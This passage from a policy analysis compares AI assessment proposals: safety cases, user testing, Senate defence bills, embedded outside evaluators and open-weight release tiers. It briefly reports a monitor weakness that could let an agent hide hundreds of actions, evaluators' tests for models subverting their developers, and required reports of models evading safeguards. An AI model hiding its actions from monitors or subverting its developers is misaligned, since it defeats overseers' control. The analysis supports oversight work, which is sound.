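They also concede that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, which is the best reason to call such findings vague. Numerical scores also vary with the analyst, as the choice between counting per vehicle and per month showed, but they at least share a consistent format. A partial remedy is to end every finding with a requirement that somebody can test. For example, "each approval lapses after 12 hours" can be tested, unlike "officers must remain attentive".

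### Safety cases for a stated use

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case that AI researchers have taken from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Under this definition, a safety case must show that a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given way". The phrase "in a given way" matters most because it requires the writer to name the use.

For the classifier that labels vehicles in drone video, the top claim might be that officers at one headquarters can safely use one version of it, over one desert region, for up to 50 targets per shift. Three claims would support it: the software rarely mislabels vehicles in that region, officers catch most of the remaining errors at that pace, and nobody can move the software to a city or speed up the queue without a new approval. Trials can support the claims about errors, but evidence for the claim about approvals has to come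 from the institution's access controls and its records of who changed what.

A case like this also shows which evidence to redo after a change. If the supplier replaces the model, the evidence on mislabelling is out of date, but the access controls may be fine. If a war doubles the pace, the evidence about officers is out of date even though the software is the same.

A long chain of plausible claims can look stronger than it is. If a case rests on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is about 77%. With ten, it is about 60%. A false assumption doesn't always lead to harm, but readers should know how many assumptions a case rests on.

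AISI has published sketches of safety cases since it made them a research topic in 2024, including an argument that a model is incapable of serious hacking. The closest thing to a public test was OpenAI's September incident, in which a safety case failed. Because OpenAI had written down its assumption about internet access, it could at least identify exactly what had been wrong. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases for AI.

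The timing of an assessment also matters, because a developer that has already paid to build a model wants to deploy it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes arguments about alignment that developers make at that stage to justify deployment. OpenAI now requires reviews before staff use and before release, which give managers two chances to say no before customers are waiting.

### Testing the software with the people who use it

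Assessment in context means testing a system together with its users and the institution around them, as well as on its own. Operational testers already do some of this for weapons. The proposal is to extend this testing to software that advises people, and to vary conditions the institution controls, such as pace and staffing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of the targets the software proposes are wrong, and officers catch 80% of the errors when they have ten minutes per target but only 10% when they have 20 seconds. Of 1,000 proposed targets, 50 would be wrong, and officers would approve 10 of those at the slower pace and 45 at the faster one. A laboratory test of the software would show a 5% error rate in both cases.

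Testers could measure how often officers catch errors by adding targets known to be wrong to the queue. Airport X-ray machines similarly sometimes show screeners images of weapons that aren't in the bag. If officers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to show whether they are checking targets or approving them routinely. Officers will take more care if they know they are being tested, so it would be better to plant errors during ordinary work. That would require a reliable block on firing at planted targets, and a failure of the block could kill someone.

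There appears to be no public result of this kind for any AI targeting aid. The published figures are about labour. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. This reduction is impressive, but it may also leave a hundredth as many people to notice a mistake.

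Civilian researchers treat the question as unsolved. Bengio and colleagues list assessing effects after release among their research priorities, along with tests that better reflect real-world reliability. Of these methods, only a trial with real users could measure emotional dependence, though it would have to run for months.

Like operational tests of weapons, these trials can expose operator error but not misuse by the owner.

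### What the Senate proposes for the Pentagon

The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft defence act on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Today reports that the draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow an earlier bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The details below come from that earlier bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and the committee may have changed some of them.

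The Coons-Reed bill would require an under secretary to review autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities" before prototyping and again before fielding. The mention of AI capabilities could extend these reviews to software that suggests targets, which Directive 3000.09 leaves outside its senior reviews. But the bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the exemption covers targeting software.

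The most useful clause may be the one requiring the Pentagon's test director to make sure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. This would close the gap in the middle tier of acquisition, but the Pentagon has been shrinking the director's office, so the clause would have little effect without funding.

Other clauses are weaker. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier sent a new model every month, one approval could cover 36 versions, although testers would still have to check that later changes hadn't damaged safety features. The under secretary could waive an updated legal review during a conflict, when lawyers have the most to examine.

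The Coons-Reed bill would also allow a weapon that no person continuously monitors, if the secretary of defence found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Comparing it with those alternatives is a sensible test. Courts may strike down the committees' power to object, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress can't veto executive decisions by itself.

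The bill, too, mostly leaves out misuse by the owner. It sorts weapons into two levels by the danger they would pose to people if they were to "fail to act as designed". A weapon that carries out an unlawful order exactly has not failed in that sense. The bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to track people in the United States without a warrant, but it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". This exemption is close to the "any lawful use" that Hegseth demanded from suppliers.

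The committee's text would have the Pentagon log near misses along with failures. Near misses are valuable because they are common. Suppose, for illustration, that a system kills someone by mistake once a year and nearly does so 30 times. If an update doubles the danger, near misses would rise from about five every two months to about ten, and analysts might notice within half a year. Deaths would rise from one a year to two, and analysts could mistake that for bad luck for a long time. A deliberate unlawful strike would not belong in the log, though, because it is neither a failure nor a near miss.

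None of this is law. The House committee's version, approved five days earlier, would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leave the details to the department. By early December, there was no public sign that the Senate's provisions had survived the negotiations between the two chambers.

Another Senate bill deals with the companies that supply the models. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described the proposal, by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. Under the bill, companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more would tell the department who can access their models' weights, what security incidents they suspect, and when a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would report a theft of weights or a similar incident within 72 hours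 of discovering it, and troubling model behaviour within seven days of finding it material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate.

This would give one large customer a view, perhaps a substantial one, of what happens inside the developers before release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has examined the claim yet. If the number is even roughly right, outsiders had heard of only a small share of the incidents.

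The Banks-Gillibrand bill would leave out smaller suppliers, such as a start-up selling a narrow targeting program for $20 million. It also addresses only dangers to the Pentagon, so it requires nothing on how the Pentagon uses the models. It was a separate bill in October, and there is no sign that it has become part of the 2027 defence act.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company, on different terms. OpenAI had held a smaller trial that summer with two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, and its terms were different again.

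| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Two people for three weeks |
| Employees they can talk to | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Some technical staff |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; no internal Slack messages | Escorted on site, on devices that stayed there |
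| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose on their own |

The summer trial produced the only measured result so far. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. The researchers found these weaknesses in three weeks, which is a strong argument for giving outside researchers access. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

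Anthropic's arrangement gives assessors more freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions the company thinks an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Only METR has the fullest access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

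Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September, but the terms announced on 16 November fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

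Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limit its use of what employees say. Apollo can publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI has some reason for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But employees are the people most likely to know about a rushed release, and a manager could reduce what outsiders learn by putting very little in writing.

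Apollo will test four claims, and they read like the supporting claims in a safety case:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are good questions about a model that misbehaves, but they don't cover a model that obeys a customer who wants to do something wrong, or one that gradually makes its users lonelier.

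OpenAI's other assessors will also study technical subjects. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of one kind of training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

### Secrecy and capture

Secrecy limits all of these proposals, because a full description of a hole in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. OpenAI got a 61-page report on the summer trial, while the public got a summary. That division is reasonable as long as whoever can act on the details has them and readers can tell how much is missing. Anthropic's rule that METR can call a redaction unjustified is therefore more useful than it seems, because it lets an outsider alert readers to something they should ask about without revealing it. UA.News'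 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but can withhold it for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these motives lay behind a decision to withhold data.

Assessors may also come to depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic requires that its assessors hold no shares in the company and not rely on it financially. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team may not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These are sensible precautions against conflicts of interest and leaks, but the main source of pressure remains, because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their assessors and could decline to invite them back. Anthropic compares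 the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators choose the examiners they station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect.

A law could make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. OpenAI has asked Congress to require independent assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning*. If a regulator chose the assessors and paid them from a fee on all large developers, a company could not drop an assessor for being difficult. But legal independence doesn't guarantee resources, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office show.

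### Tiers for open weights

Unlike other kinds of release, publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence beforehand. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered approach in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Developers would share more capable models under suitable conditions and restrict or withhold them if there were a credible threat of misuse.

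One version of such a ladder might begin with use on the developer's own computers, continue with copies for vetted researchers, and end with publication. At each step, staff would retrain the model to remove its refusals, as a malicious user would, and then test it. OpenAI did something similar with its open model in 2025. Bengio and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, and note that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove later.

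Nobody has tried the full scheme. Its main weakness is the unilateralist's curse. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous, and they say that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Licence terms can't make up for the missing assessment, since Meta's terms reportedly failed to prevent Chinese military use of its models.

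Tiers would probably delay release more than prevent it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so if one developer holds back a model, another is likely to publish something similar within a year. That delay can be long enough to repair software or screen orders for synthetic DNA, but it does little against harms that no one is preparing for. OpenAI wants federal rules to leave open models alone, so developers would decide for themselves on the least reversible kind of release.

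### Responsible innovation among civilian developers

Most proposals concern a few large companies and one very large customer. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) address civilian developers more broadly in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. They ask developers to practise "responsible innovation", which means looking for the risks of their research or product, including risks they wouldn't usually consider, and acting to reduce them.

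Under a wider assessment, a small firm that writes software to steer crop-spraying drones would ask at the design stage who else might want the software, and would notice that a militia could use it to drop explosives. The firm might then check who its customers are, or prevent the software from releasing a load over a road. The usual military and company assessments would not cover this firm, because it has no defence contract and no frontier model.

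Boulanin and colleagues distinguish misuse, accidents and "structural" risks, meaning unintended damage that AI does to society at large. Their examples include the erosion of trust in public debate and sharper military competition between states. Theirs is one of the few proposals that treat gradual harm as a main subject. However, they define misuse as use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find harmful. Under that definition, using a surveillance tool against protesters isn't misuse if its creators built it to a government's specification.

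Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts and held workshops and roundtables between 2022 and 2025, but they did not run a trial, so they could not measure how many risks the practice prevents. Smaller firms commonly said that addressing military or criminal uses of their products was rarely a top priority and that they felt much less able to do so than large companies. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance will not be enough, because careful firms bear costs that careless rivals avoid. They want governments to provide testing facilities and help for small firms, and to set minimum standards for all.

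### The cost in time

All these procedures take time, and OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. An STPA study takes weeks of engineers' work and the summer trial at OpenAI took three weeks, but the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days.

Much of the work doesn't have to be repeated for each model, though. When a supplier replaces the model behind a targeting aid, the headquarters still has the same officers, orders and reports. Pereira and colleagues updated their diagrams when the missile defence system changed and examined only the differences. A headquarters could do its main analysis once, before it has any model to install, and spend the 30 days on error rates and on whatever the new model can do that the old one couldn't. Fixes, such as adding an expiry time to an approval, are also much easier to make before anyone has built the screen.

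Delay is harder to avoid when assessing effects that appear slowly, because a six-month study of emotional dependence can't be finished in 30 days. A gradual release would at least limit the harm while the study runs.

The table compares what the proposals would cover if their backers carried them out as described. "Partly" means a proposal covers only some cases or depends on a choice by the people being assessed.

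| Proposal | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by the owner | Early release | Internal use | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Yes, as a cause of unsafe orders | Partly, if the diagram includes commanders or executives | Partly, if the diagram includes the decision to release | Yes | Partly, where safeguards weaken over time |
| Safety case for a stated use | Partly | Partly, by limiting the approved use | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
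| Testing software with its users | Little | Little, beyond the effects of pace | Yes | Partly | Only in long trials |
| Senate committee's defence text | Partly, through tests against adversaries | Little | Yes, for the systems it covers | Partly, for prototypes | Partly, through monitoring and near-miss records |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Yes, for theft and sabotage | No | Little | Yes, through reports to the Pentagon | No |
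| Assessors inside companies | Partly | Partly, for the company but not its customers | Partly, with no power to stop a release | Yes | Little so far |
| Release tiers for open weights | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Responsible innovation | Yes | Little | Partly | Little | Yes |
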